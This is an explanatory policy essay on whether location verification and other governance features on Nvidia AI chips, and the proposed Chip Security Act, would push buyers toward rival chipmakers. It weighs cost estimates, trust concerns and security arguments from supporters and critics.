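# Whether governance features on Nvidia chips alone would push buyers to rival AI chips

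## What the features do and who would be affected

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that other companies use to train and run large AI systems. The United States bars sales of the most powerful ones to China, but smugglers bring some in anyway. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling to senators in December 2026. Legislators and researchers have therefore proposed governance features. These are functions in a chip, its firmware (the built-in software that operates it) or its other software that let someone other than the owner verify or limit where or how the chip runs. A feature is unilateral when Nvidia's chips have it and rival chips do not, whether Nvidia chose it or a rule imposed it. Critics of these proposals warn that buyers would switch to other suppliers.

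A cloud company in Malaysia might have to choose between two clusters, each made of several thousand chips wired together to work as one machine. The chips in Nvidia's cluster would have to prove once a day roughly where they are. AMD, another American designer, would offer a cluster with no such condition. The daily check would have a direct cost for the buyer in money, performance and staff time. It may also have a trust cost, which is the loss the buyer expects from possible spying, being cut off or new security holes that it associates with the check. Choosing AMD would have a switching cost, which is what the company would pay to move its software, staff and data centres to AMD's chips.

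Defection means that a buyer moves purchases from Nvidia to a rival because of a governance feature. For the Malaysian company, defecting makes sense only if the direct cost and the trust cost together exceed the switching cost plus the extra value Nvidia's cluster would otherwise have over AMD's. If the company would have chosen AMD anyway for its better price, it has not defected, even if it complains about tracking. Defection is therefore hard to identify from sales figures.

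### How location verification works

Location verification means checking roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its signed reply to a server at a known place. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that this method relies on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip that proves its identity and configuration. Recent Nvidia chips can already produce these statements.

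Each chip holds a secret key that should never leave it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip. A "landmark" server at a known location starts a timer and sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back. The server then stops the timer and checks the signature. A smuggler cannot replay an old answer because the number is new each time, and a decoy computer near the server cannot answer for the chip without its key.

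The elapsed time then sets a limit on distance. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the Malaysian company's chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from the landmark in Singapore, and a valid reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore. It is not in Shenzhen, where traders sell smuggled Nvidia chips, because Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres away and a reply from there would take more than 17 milliseconds even in a vacuum.

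The true distance is almost certainly much shorter than 1,500 kilometres. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. Bends in the cables, router delays and the time the chip takes to sign reduce the distance further. A cautious regulator would still use the larger figure, because someone determined to cheat could send the signal by radio, which is faster than fibre.

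A slow reply is much less informative. If the same chip in Kuala Lumpur replies after 40 milliseconds because the network is congested, the formula gives a limit of 6,000 kilometres, and a circle of that radius includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. The check can show that a chip is somewhere permitted, but not that it is somewhere forbidden. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be in China, broken, or in a crate. Adding more landmarks helps, since the chip must lie inside every circle, and placing them close to the big data centres helps too.

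For this reason, the method needs people on the ground. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research group at Georgetown University, compares timed pings with physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation. It judges them on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The report finds pings and physical inspections the most feasible, with pings producing leads for inspectors to follow up. It also concludes that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Satellite positioning is no substitute because, as Transformer notes, GPS signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

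A successful check shows that a particular chip was switched on, connected and within some radius of a landmark at a particular moment. It does not show the chip's street address, what data it holds, what program it is running or who is using it. If a Chinese firm rents the cluster in Kuala Lumpur over the internet, the chips still pass every location check. Congress is addressing such remote rentals in a separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act.

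Thousands of checks a day give the operator of the landmarks a record of how many chips a company has in a region, when they came online and went offline, and which network addresses they answered from. A buyer with competitors or secrets may care more about that record than about the radius.

### Metering, workload checks and remote disabling

Usage metering records how much computation a chip has done, but not what the computation was. The chip keeps a running count, signs it and passes it on. Someone reading the counts could see that a cluster had done enough computation to train a very large model, without knowing whether it had trained one.

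Workload verification checks what kind of task a chip is running. It usually distinguishes training, which builds a model, from inference, which uses a finished model to answer requests. The evidence might be a signed record of the software that ran, or indirect signs such as the pattern of traffic between chips. Either reveals more about a customer's business than a chip's location does, and a bank or an AI developer would want to know exactly what information leaves its premises.

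Remote disabling, often called a kill switch, means switching off or slowing a chip from a distance. In one design, the chip slows or stops when it receives a command. In another, it needs a licence that someone must keep renewing, and it slows or stops if the renewals end. Geofencing is a related feature that prevents a chip from working outside an approved area.

Unlike the other features, remote disabling gives an outsider control over a machine that may have cost billions of dollars, and an error or a political quarrel could shut that machine down. Location checks, metering and workload verification only provide information, so the worst direct risk to the buyer is a leak or an accusation. Public debate often confuses the two kinds of feature. When Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, the company answered that they contain no kill switches or backdoors.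 Transformer points out that timed location checks need neither.

### The kinds of buyer

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They run data centres in many countries and employ large security and compliance teams, so a daily ping would add little to the monitoring they already do. They also design their own AI chips, which they could use if they dislike Nvidia's terms.

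Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, mostly Nvidia's. Many have borrowed heavily to buy their hardware, and a neocloud that can't rent out its chips is in serious financial trouble. Their own view of a tracking feature therefore matters less than their customers' view, so they have to guess how potential customers will react to it.

AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train and sell the models. They rent most of their chips and own some. Above all, they need to protect the model itself, a file that a thief could copy, so they would closely examine any feature that creates a new way to access the machine. They might never notice a location check that runs at the level of the data centre.

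Sovereign buyers are governments, or companies acting for them, that buy AI chips for national use. They are often paying partly for independence from foreign control. A feature under US government control reduces that independence, even if it works perfectly and costs nothing.

Banks, insurers, hospitals and other regulated firms have to answer to regulators for where their data goes and who can access their systems. For these firms, the burden of trusting a governance feature may be paperwork. A new connection to an outside server means a new risk assessment, and perhaps a long exchange with a regulator who has never seen such a connection before.

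Ordinary location verification, which relies on pings from landmark servers, fails outright only for operators of air-gapped sites, who keep their computers off the internet. These operators include defence ministries, intelligence agencies, and some laboratories and industrial firms. They would have to open a connection, which defeats the purpose of the air gap, or prove their chips' location some other way.

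The groups overlap, since a sovereign buyer may run an air-gapped site and a hyperscaler may rent capacity from a neocloud. Within each group, the owner of a chip has to deal with the feature, while a tenant may only read about it in a contract.

### Nvidia alone, all American vendors, or everyone

The Malaysian company could avoid the location check by buying from AMD because only Nvidia's chips had it. If AMD's chips had the check too, switching would not avoid it.

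If only Nvidia's chips have the feature, a buyer can avoid it by going to any other supplier, including American ones whose chips are close substitutes. Nvidia partly put itself in this position on 30 November 2026, when it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must adopt Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software for data-centre chips. If all American vendors have the feature, a buyer who objects can no longer switch to AMD or Google and has to look to a non-American supplier, such as the Chinese company Huawei. If every vendor has it, the buyer can only accept the feature or buy fewer chips.

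People on both sides of the debate conflate these cases. Transformer reports an argument that a tracking mandate could set off an international exodus from American technology and make Huawei the more viable option. That argument concerns all American vendors, so it has little bearing on whether a cloud company would switch from Nvidia to AMD, which is much easier. Buyers' motives can also differ. A buyer who distrusts Nvidia's software gains something by switching to AMD, but one who distrusts the American government gains much less, because AMD is subject to the same government.

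A rule from Congress would turn an Nvidia-only feature into a requirement for American chip exports generally, so buyers who had switched to AMD to avoid the feature would face it there too. How long the feature would remain exclusive to Nvidia therefore depends a good deal on one bill.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exported advanced AI chips to have some means of detecting diversion, meaning illegal transfer to a forbidden destination. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. In August, Huizenga drafted the measure as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), but it did not become law that year.

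The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports a 42 to 0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. Either way, the committee showed no division. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

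The bill's supporters then turned again to the defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Senate's version was set to include the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, approved it on 3 December, after House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the three bills. As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, and negotiators had not yet released the defence bill's final text, which Bloomberg expected within days.

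Industry has publicly opposed the measure. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account comes from an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

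The bill has changed a good deal since 2025, mostly in the direction of flexibility. In the copy of the original that the House China Select Committee published, a "chip security mechanism" is any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one, with no list of examples. The later text has a list. The fullest version is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House defence bill in June. It has four entries:

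- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations that all chips are accounted for, made by a company with its headquarters in the United States, by its subsidiary, or by another entity that the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

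In the second entry, "attestation" means a company's formal declaration, not a chip's signed statement. The company must keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

An American hyperscaler with a data centre in Frankfurt could probably meet the requirement with such declarations, without its chips ever responding to a ping. An air-gapped site could accept auditors. The Malaysian neocloud would more likely face audits or pings because it has no American parent company to vouch for it. The Secretary, not the buyer, chooses the mechanism and may set different ones for different regions and parties, so two sovereign buyers could receive the same chip on quite different terms.

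Audits may also be less strict than they sound. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who supports stricter controls, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, which would give a smuggler time to move things around. That looseness also makes audits less of a burden for honest buyers.

Huizenga's amendment does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. It does not prohibit kill switches either, which a wary foreign buyer might notice. The Secretary could keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. The regulations would have to explain how the rules apply in countries with strict privacy or data-localisation laws, and allow some flexibility there.

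The deadlines are long. Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to use, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to bring the requirement into force. Rehman points out that the 2025 version allowed 180 days for that last step. Stronger mechanisms could follow, but the first assessment of them would not be due for two years, and the Secretary would then have up to two more years to impose them. If the bill became law in December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027, and a feature could remain exclusive to Nvidia chips for at least most of a year.

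The rules would cover chips by export-control category, not by vendor, so they would apply to AMD's exported data-centre chips as well as Nvidia's. Huizenga's text also makes some provision for buyers switching to foreign suppliers. The Secretary would assess every year how foreign AI chips compare with American ones, and could waive the requirements altogether. To do so, the Secretary would have to find that the requirements unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that other export-control powers have not dealt with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

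## The view that buyers would barely notice

Supporters of the Chip Security Act doubt that buyers would ever give the Secretary a reason to use that waiver. They describe a location check so cheap and unobtrusive that a customer comparing Nvidia with a rival would hardly consider it. Their argument has five premises:

- A location check costs very little to build and run.
- It does not affect a chip's performance.
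- It reads none of the customer's data.
- The chips already contain the functions that it needs.
- Nvidia's lead is far larger than any burden that remains.

If all five hold, the Malaysian cloud company has almost nothing to set against Nvidia's cluster and buys what it would have bought anyway.

The premises of this view come from think tanks and advocacy groups that were defending a rule for every American vendor. Their points about cost, performance and data also apply to a feature that only Nvidia's chips have. But buyers could avoid an Nvidia-only feature by switching to AMD, and Nvidia may not lead AMD by as much as it leads Huawei.

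### The supporters' case

Supporters of this view argue that the chips Nvidia already ships could run the checks. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) argues that the checks would most likely rely on attestation, which advanced chips can already perform, so the hardware would not have to change. *The Chip Security Act* (2025), from the technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), suggests that a standard firmware update could be enough, and that the update should in principle reach chips Nvidia has already exported.

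Both point to a demonstration in which a small team of self-described generalist software engineers got ping-based location working on the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute who used to write firmware at Intel, also did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia. Transformer cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, of as little as six months.

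A prototype on one chip doesn't show that the method works for a hundred thousand chips behind corporate firewalls, and trade associations have asked for validation at global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, calls this a Catch-22 in *The Chip Security Act* because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. The complaint seems fair, but evidence that the method works at scale is still missing.

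On performance, CAIS Action Fund compares the check to temperature monitoring, which runs separately from AI training. The group offers no measurements, but the workload is tiny. In an unsigned technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, each landmark typically sends 20 pings in a row and keeps the fastest reply. If 100 landmarks did this once a day, they would generate 2,000 short exchanges. An ordinary processor next to the AI chip would handle most of the work, and the AI chip would only sign messages. A customer training a model would be unlikely to notice.

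The privacy argument is that a signed number and its arrival time contain nothing from the chip's memory. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that a check would "reveal nothing about what's going on inside the chip" and would not reveal its exact location either. IAPS presents the system as a way for owners to prove a claim about their chips' location without letting outsiders watch what the chips do.

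CAIS Action Fund adds that data-centre operators already record each chip's temperature and power consumption, and that Nvidia promotes this monitoring to its customers. Power readings can reveal when a company is training a model. The group reasons that a customer who accepts such monitoring has little cause to object to a check that locates a chip to within about 50 miles.

Supporters also think that buyers could gain from the check. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that without verification, Washington must choose between broad restrictions, which increase demand for Chinese chips, and generous exports, which smugglers exploit. Verification would let Washington approve more sales to places where it now fears diversion. For the Malaysian company, a chip that can prove its location might be the only advanced chip it can get a licence for, and the check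 would then be a reason to prefer Nvidia. This depends on Washington loosening its licensing in return, which the technology doesn't guarantee.

### What the estimates add up to

IAPS's 2024 study *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a similar sum for the firmware update alone, but the study's figure also covers the landmark servers and their upkeep.

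The estimate is so low partly because the system only has to show that a chip is outside China and other restricted countries. A few landmarks would cover all of South America or Africa, where restricted countries are thousands of kilometres away. Parts of Asia and eastern Europe would need one for each major city or subregion. IAPS concludes that the world would probably need several dozen landmarks at most.

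The study estimates, in a footnote it describes as extremely tentative, that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty servers would therefore cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years. That is under $1 million, but at the upper end it leaves only $100,000 for engineers to write, test and maintain the software.

A larger estimate, which Transformer also attributes to IAPS, assumes 100 to 500 new servers near major data centres at roughly $25,000 a year each:

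100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

Over three years, the upper figure comes to $37.5 million, about forty times the most that the footnote implies for 40 servers. That is still tiny beside Nvidia's data-centre revenue, now roughly $100 billion a quarter. If Nvidia paid $12.5 million a year and passed all of it on to buyers, it would add about $31 to every $1 million of sales, or about $62 if its revenue were half as large.

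The cost could fall on far fewer chips. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). If only those chips bore the $12.5 million, each would cost an extra $125 a year. CAIS Action Fund values the 140,000 chips it believes smugglers took to China in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. Even then, a year of location checks would cost about a third of one percent of a chip's price.

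Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from differences in accuracy. AI Frontiers cites research that found good accuracy around the world with fewer than 500 landmarks, and notes that a network concentrated around smuggling routes could be smaller and cheaper. The unsigned outline cites a European experiment that located machines to within about 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks, and an American one that needed 450 for similar precision. Several dozen landmarks are enough to rule out China as the location for most of the world's chips, but too few to identify the city a chip is in.

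The price per server also matters. The H100 demonstration ran on Google's cloud, so the system's operator might rent most of its landmark servers. Renting would save time and money, but a regulator would have to trust the cloud company to keep each server where it is supposed to be.

### Why CSET calls the cost non-trivial

CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen reached a more cautious conclusion in September 2026, judging that the United States could deploy location verification for a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They considered a whole enforcement programme, in which one body would track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and a certified third party would run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports. Inspectors would then have to visit some of the chips that failed verification.

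The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare pings with physical inspections, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. This is strong evidence that pings are better value for a regulator, but weaker evidence that they are cheap, because sending inspectors around the world is expensive. The comparison was also about catching smugglers, so it offers little evidence about the burden on honest customers.

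Whether a cost is "non-trivial" also depends on who pays it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has a small budget. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a newer IAPS report, puts the administration's request for the 2027 fiscal year at $450 million. A bill of $12.5 million would take nearly 3 percent of that, but only about 0.003 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. So CSET's caution and the supporters' confidence are compatible, at least regarding the landmarks. Avellar still describes the method as relatively low-cost, though it reveals little about chips in transit or in warehouses.

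Neither estimate includes the buyer's own work. Firewalls normally block the pings, so every chip owner would have to change its network settings to let them through, and its security team would want to review the change. After that, the main nuisance would probably be compliant chips that fail the check.

In an example from IAPS, a chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka, and the signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. If the signal travels at the speed of light in optical fibre, the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China. The more cautious assumption, the speed of light in a vacuum, raises the limit to about 1,400 kilometres. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so the check can no longer clear the chip, even though its Japanese owner has done nothing wrong.

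IAPS experimented with real ping times and found that assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum might fail to clear legitimate chips in more than half of cases. Operators can reduce the problem by adding landmarks, measuring normal delays between them, and waiting for a pattern over several days before flagging a chip. Some honest owners would still have to answer questions. Avellar suggests using anomalies to trigger video or on-site inspections, which take far more of a customer's time than a ping.

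These costs are still small next to the price of a cluster. Suppose the Malaysian company buys 4,000 chips at $50,000 each, for $200 million. Its share of the landmarks, at the unfavourable $125 per chip, is $500,000 a year. Staff to maintain the connection and deal with failed checks might add another $500,000 a year, which is probably a high estimate. The direct cost is then $1 million a year, or 0.5% of the purchase price, and a discount of that size would not win AMD many customers.

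### Nvidia's private answer

The cost estimates assume that Nvidia can build the feature without much trouble. Foster's account from November 2026, which Nvidia has not confirmed, supports this. According to Newsroom America's report of his account, Nvidia's representatives said of the proposed measures, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said he had not asked them why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

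Foster was recalling a conversation about a bill he supports, so his account deserves some caution. The remark is also ambiguous, since Nvidia may have meant that it could comply through inspections or company declarations instead of pings. According to AI Frontiers, however, Nvidia had publicly acknowledged in 2025 that a system for transmitting limited location information was technically feasible.

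Nvidia's own products are better evidence. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the company privately demonstrated location software before releasing any. The software would be an optional update, mainly for monitoring chip performance, and would use signal delays to indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia now says that its Fleet Intelligence service lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. This makes the industry association's doubts about feasibility hard to maintain, at least for newer chips. The service relies on attestation that Nvidia supports only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Voltgrid News reports, so the many H100s already in data centres may not get the easy update that FAI had hoped for.

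### A low direct cost is not a low trust cost

Supporters of this view have good evidence that a basic location check would cost buyers little. They have much less evidence about what buyers would fear from it, and those fears could easily affect buyers' decisions more than the cost of the check.

Suppose the Malaysian company thinks there is a 1 percent chance each year that the feature, or something Washington later adds to it, will leave it unable to use its $200 million cluster. The expected loss is $2 million a year, twice the generous estimate of the direct cost. At 5 percent, it is $10 million. Nobody knows what probability a real buyer would assign, and it can't be estimated from the price of a landmark server.

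The privacy argument does remove one reason for distrust. A competent engineer can confirm that a timed signature contains no customer data, which should reassure a buyer who worries only about the contents of its models. But the buyer must also believe that the software does what its documentation describes and that a later update won't change this. CAIS Action Fund answers that the software would be transparent and under the owner's control. An owner with full control could switch it off, though, and a mandatory check has to prevent or penalise that. Dorsey points to Nvidia's opt-in service and asks only that its use become compulsory, but a wary buyer would mind that compulsion most.

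Some of the legal reassurance is also weaker than it looks. CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act explicitly forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only avoids requiring them. The group also promises that location data will stay with companies unless they find credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That promise is hard to reconcile with Huizenga's 2026 text, which would allow the Secretary to keep a record of chips and users.

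The proposals also give buyers reason to worry about measures that go beyond a simple location check. IAPS discusses regulators who might one day throttle chips remotely or lock them down, and compares this to printer cartridges that don't work in the wrong region. The unsigned outline suggests that chips could slow or shut down after failed checks, but only after engineers have thoroughly validated the system. Foster told Reuters that he wants rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting up, and he plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips. If legitimate chips often fail the location check, as in the Tokyo example, owners have good reason to ask what a failure might lead to in five years.

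Such additions are more likely because the cheap version is weak. FAI concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need significant further research. According to Voltgrid News, CSET says pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to distinguish reliably between neighbouring data centres. If smugglers learn to beat the pings, regulators will want something stronger, and the estimate of less than $1 million will no longer apply to what buyers are asked to accept.

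Supporters could still be right that the features would do little damage to buyers' trust, but they would need evidence from customers' behavior. Fleet Intelligence offers a little. Customers enrolled more than 100,000 chips in it while it was still optional, so at least some owners were comfortable with software that can indicate location, though they also got a monitoring tool in return. Nvidia has not disclosed how many chips were eligible, so outsiders cannot tell whether most customers accepted the offer or ignored it.

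## The view that governments and privacy-sensitive customers would leave

Opponents of the Chip Security Act think that losing buyers' trust would cost American chipmakers far more than the feature itself. In the strongest form of their argument, they accept most of what supporters claim about the engineering, including that a location check may be cheap and may read none of the customer's data. They argue that some buyers would still leave because they would come to see the chip as an instrument of the American government, and would pay more or accept slower hardware to avoid that.

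According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, chipmakers worry less about the feature's technical burden than about losing markets where customers value sovereignty. CSIS expects governments and firms in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe to increasingly look for other suppliers.

### Who speaks for the sellers

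Most of the warnings come from companies that sell chips or from groups that represent them. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) warned that rushed mandates could undermine global trust in American chips. Isaacs (2025), an SIA vice president, told a Senate committee that the association represents 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, which almost certainly includes AMD. SIA was therefore speaking for Nvidia's American rivals as well as Nvidia.

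The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) has 80 member companies, including chip designers, cloud providers and leading AI developers, so it represents large buyers of AI chips as well as sellers. But its warnings are about what foreign customers would do, not what its members would do. TechNet is another technology trade association.

Neither CSIS nor the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group, sells chips, though the Center's website also carries submissions by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry body.

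Sellers may well be right about their customers, since they hear the complaints first. They also have an interest in avoiding a rule that would create work for them and make them report diverted chips. Like the bill's supporters, these groups were arguing about a rule for every American vendor, so they usually have Chinese rivals in mind.

### American visibility into foreign data centres

TechNet explains how a government might drive the switch to rival chips. Many countries regulate where companies store data and who can access it. If an American rule requires chips in a national data centre to keep proving their location, that country's officials could conclude that Washington has gained a permanent view into their infrastructure. They might then restrict American technology or require locally controlled alternatives.

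Even if the Malaysian cloud company had no objection to Nvidia's daily check, it could lose the ability to use the cluster for government work. Sovereign buyers are the most exposed to this risk, followed by the banks, hospitals and cloud companies that must follow their governments' rules.

Good evidence for this mechanism would be a tender or regulation that excludes Nvidia's chips because an outsider can verify their location, but accepts AMD's. A general preference for domestic technology would not count, because governments can have that preference even when chips are not tracked.

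Supporters reply that the US government would see very little. Dorsey makes this point about timed checks, and Huizenga's 2026 text calls for flexibility in countries with strict data laws. But that text (House Rules Committee, 2026) would also let Commerce require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to give its confirmation. Lawfully used chips sometimes fail too, so a network fault in Kuala Lumpur could be reported to BIS.

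BIS would have few people to read such files. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the bill to create work for the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million over 2026 to 2031 (CBO 2026). They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. That is hardly enough staff to watch the world's data centres, although an automated register would need few.

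According to CSIS, critics also object that a chip's location reveals little about who uses it. This conflicts with the warning that governments would be alarmed by what the checks reveal, unless governments would react to what they believe about the checks rather than to their actual results.

### Why belief is enough

TechNet argues that the "mere perception" of foreign visibility could provoke regulators even if nobody reads any user data. Perception alone can indeed reduce buyers' trust, because that trust depends on their own estimate of the risk.

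An engineer at the Malaysian company who has read the documentation might put the yearly chance of losing the use of its $200 million cluster at 0.1 percent. A director who has read about kill switches might put it at 5 percent for the same chips, which makes the expected loss fifty times as large. If the director makes the decision, the engineer's estimate may not matter.

Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, told the Senate Banking Committee on ITI's behalf that allies' concerns about American technology are unfounded but already very real. ITI expects foreign buyers to act on these concerns anyway, and argues that a mandate would add to them by creating an impression of deeper government control.

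A company's assurances may not help much, as an episode in August 2025 shows. Reuters had reported that trackers, some about as large as a smartphone, were hidden in shipments of AI chips. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Nvidia answered that it does not install secret tracking devices, Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative, and AMD refused to comment. The report remained unconfirmed and was about shipments, not features of the chips. Still, a buyer could reasonably conclude that a vendor's denial covers only its own actions.

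If only Nvidia's chips have the feature, the buyer's choice depends on how much more it trusts other suppliers. Suppose the director puts the risk at 5 percent with Nvidia and 4 percent with AMD, reasoning that Washington could find a way to cut off any American chip. Switching to AMD then reduces the expected loss by only $2 million a year, or 1 percent of the cluster's price. If the director distrusts Nvidia's software and puts AMD's risk at 1 percent, the reduction is $8 million a year. Most of the fears the trade associations describe are about Washington, so they are a better reason to buy Chinese or European chips than to buy AMD's.

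ITI also accepts that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify location; it objects to the government making them do it. By that reasoning, a feature that Nvidia chose to add should worry buyers less. But Nvidia's new rule for foreign neoclouds is meant to support Commerce Department audits, so buyers may not see much difference.

### Fear of the next feature

A buyer might accept a location check but still worry about what later software updates could add. AI clusters stay in service for years, and their owners don't write the updates.

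The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law cites Section 4(b) of the Senate's 2025 bill as a reason for this worry. The section would have Commerce and the Defense Department study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and the Center concludes that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch. That goes too far, because Section 4(b) would require only a study, but the idea has serious advocates. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND proposed chips with renewable licences and limits on which other chips they could communicate with.

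This fear would matter most to buyers who can't replace their hardware quickly, such as a government planning a national computing system or a neocloud still paying off its chips. They would have to act early, so if they are reacting to precedent, their orders should fall when Congress passes a mild rule or debates a stronger one, before anyone can disable a chip. They might instead stay with Nvidia but demand the right to refuse updates, or a refund if the company ever adds remote disabling.

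Supporters answer that the bill rules out kill switches. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, says the amended version prevents required mechanisms from affecting how chips function. This should reassure a buyer about what Commerce could demand under this law, but not about what Nvidia might add voluntarily or a later Congress might require.

The best evidence for the precedent argument is Nvidia's August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that backdoors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers and would fracture trust in American technology. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It does defend monitoring through optional software that the user controls, and says Nvidia has always supported diagnostic tools that run with the user's knowledge and consent.

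Fifteen months later, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This does not break Nvidia's promise about kill switches, because the requirement doesn't involve disabling anything. But a neocloud that was reassured in 2025 when Nvidia called Fleet Intelligence "optional" has good reason to be more cautious about the company's next promise.

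### An attack through the reporting channel

Even buyers who trust the US government could worry about hackers. The Center points out that manufacturers would sell the same chips to American agencies, allied governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Someone who found a flaw in the location system might use it to locate these customers' most sensitive computers or disrupt them. Older chips might keep the flaw after newer ones were fixed. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, similarly warns that the system could expose sensitive locations more than it protects them.

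Defence ministries, banks and AI developers with valuable models would be the most likely to leave for this reason. The clearest confirmation would be customers moving their next orders to a rival and citing a serious flaw in Fleet Intelligence or a similar service. The discovery of a flaw would not be enough, since buyers did not abandon the affected processors after researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious vulnerabilities that Nvidia mentions in its statement.

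CAIS Action Fund responds that the check would use existing attestation channels, and that a software update would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. This is a good answer for a hyperscaler that already uses attestation daily, but it is less convincing for a bank that has blocked outside connections to its chips and would now have to allow one. The check reads no customer data, but that doesn't help much, since any program that answers outside messages may contain a bug that lets an intruder do more than its designers intended.

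The Center's worst case, in which attackers shut down chips on a large scale, is much less plausible for a simple location check than for remote disabling, which would already include a way to stop the machine. With a location check, attackers would have to turn a program that signs messages into one that stops the machine.

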